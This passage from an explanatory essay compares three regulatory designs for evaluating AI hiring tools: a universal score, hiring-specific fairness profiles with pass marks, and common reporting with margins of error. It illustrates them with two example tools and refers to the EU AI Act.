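A universal score would be the easiest for an employer to read. But if it measured fairness by selection rates, Y would do better on fairness, and the employer might never learn that Y overlooks a third of the qualified people in group A. The score would also place hiring tools on the same scale as systems that read X-rays, which no buyer needs. An inspector deciding which industry to visit first might want such a scale, but would also need to know how many people each system affects and how badly errors hurt them. Whoever designed the score would have to choose the weights, and either leave out or guess at the three EU requirements for which McCormack and Bendechache found no metrics.

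Under the second design, every supplier might test for security and leaks of personal data, and suppliers of hiring tools would also complete a hiring profile. The profile could specify a set of test applicants, a fairness measure and a pass mark. If it required a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8, X would fail with 0.50 and Y would pass with 1.00. If it instead required the two true-positive rates to be within 5 percentage points of each other, X would pass and Y would fail. This design gives regulators the clear decision they need, but it makes the choice of profile very important. A legislature would be better placed to make that choice than a technical committee.

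The third design would have both suppliers test the same applicants in the same way and publish every result with its margin of error, so neither could report only the measure on which it does better. The margins would be large in this example because Group B has only 30 qualified people. X's true-positive rate of 80% for that group could easily be off by 14 points in either direction. According to McCormack and Bendechache, the EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to document their metrics, explain why those metrics are appropriate and state how accurate the system is for specific groups. But a provider can still choose metrics that its competitors don't use.

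Common reporting requires more of the reader. A small employer may not know what a true-positive rate is, and an employer that has already decided to buy Y can cite the measure that favours Y. Someone also has to judge which test applicants are qualified, and a mistake would affect every supplier's results. Without a pass mark, a very poor tool could stay on the market as long as its supplier described it accurately.

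The second and third designs can be combined. A legislature could require common reporting now and add a pass mark for hiring once it had seen how existing tools perform, without making suppliers repeat their tests. Starting with a universal score would make later changes harder, because suppliers would first have to publish the separate results behind the score.
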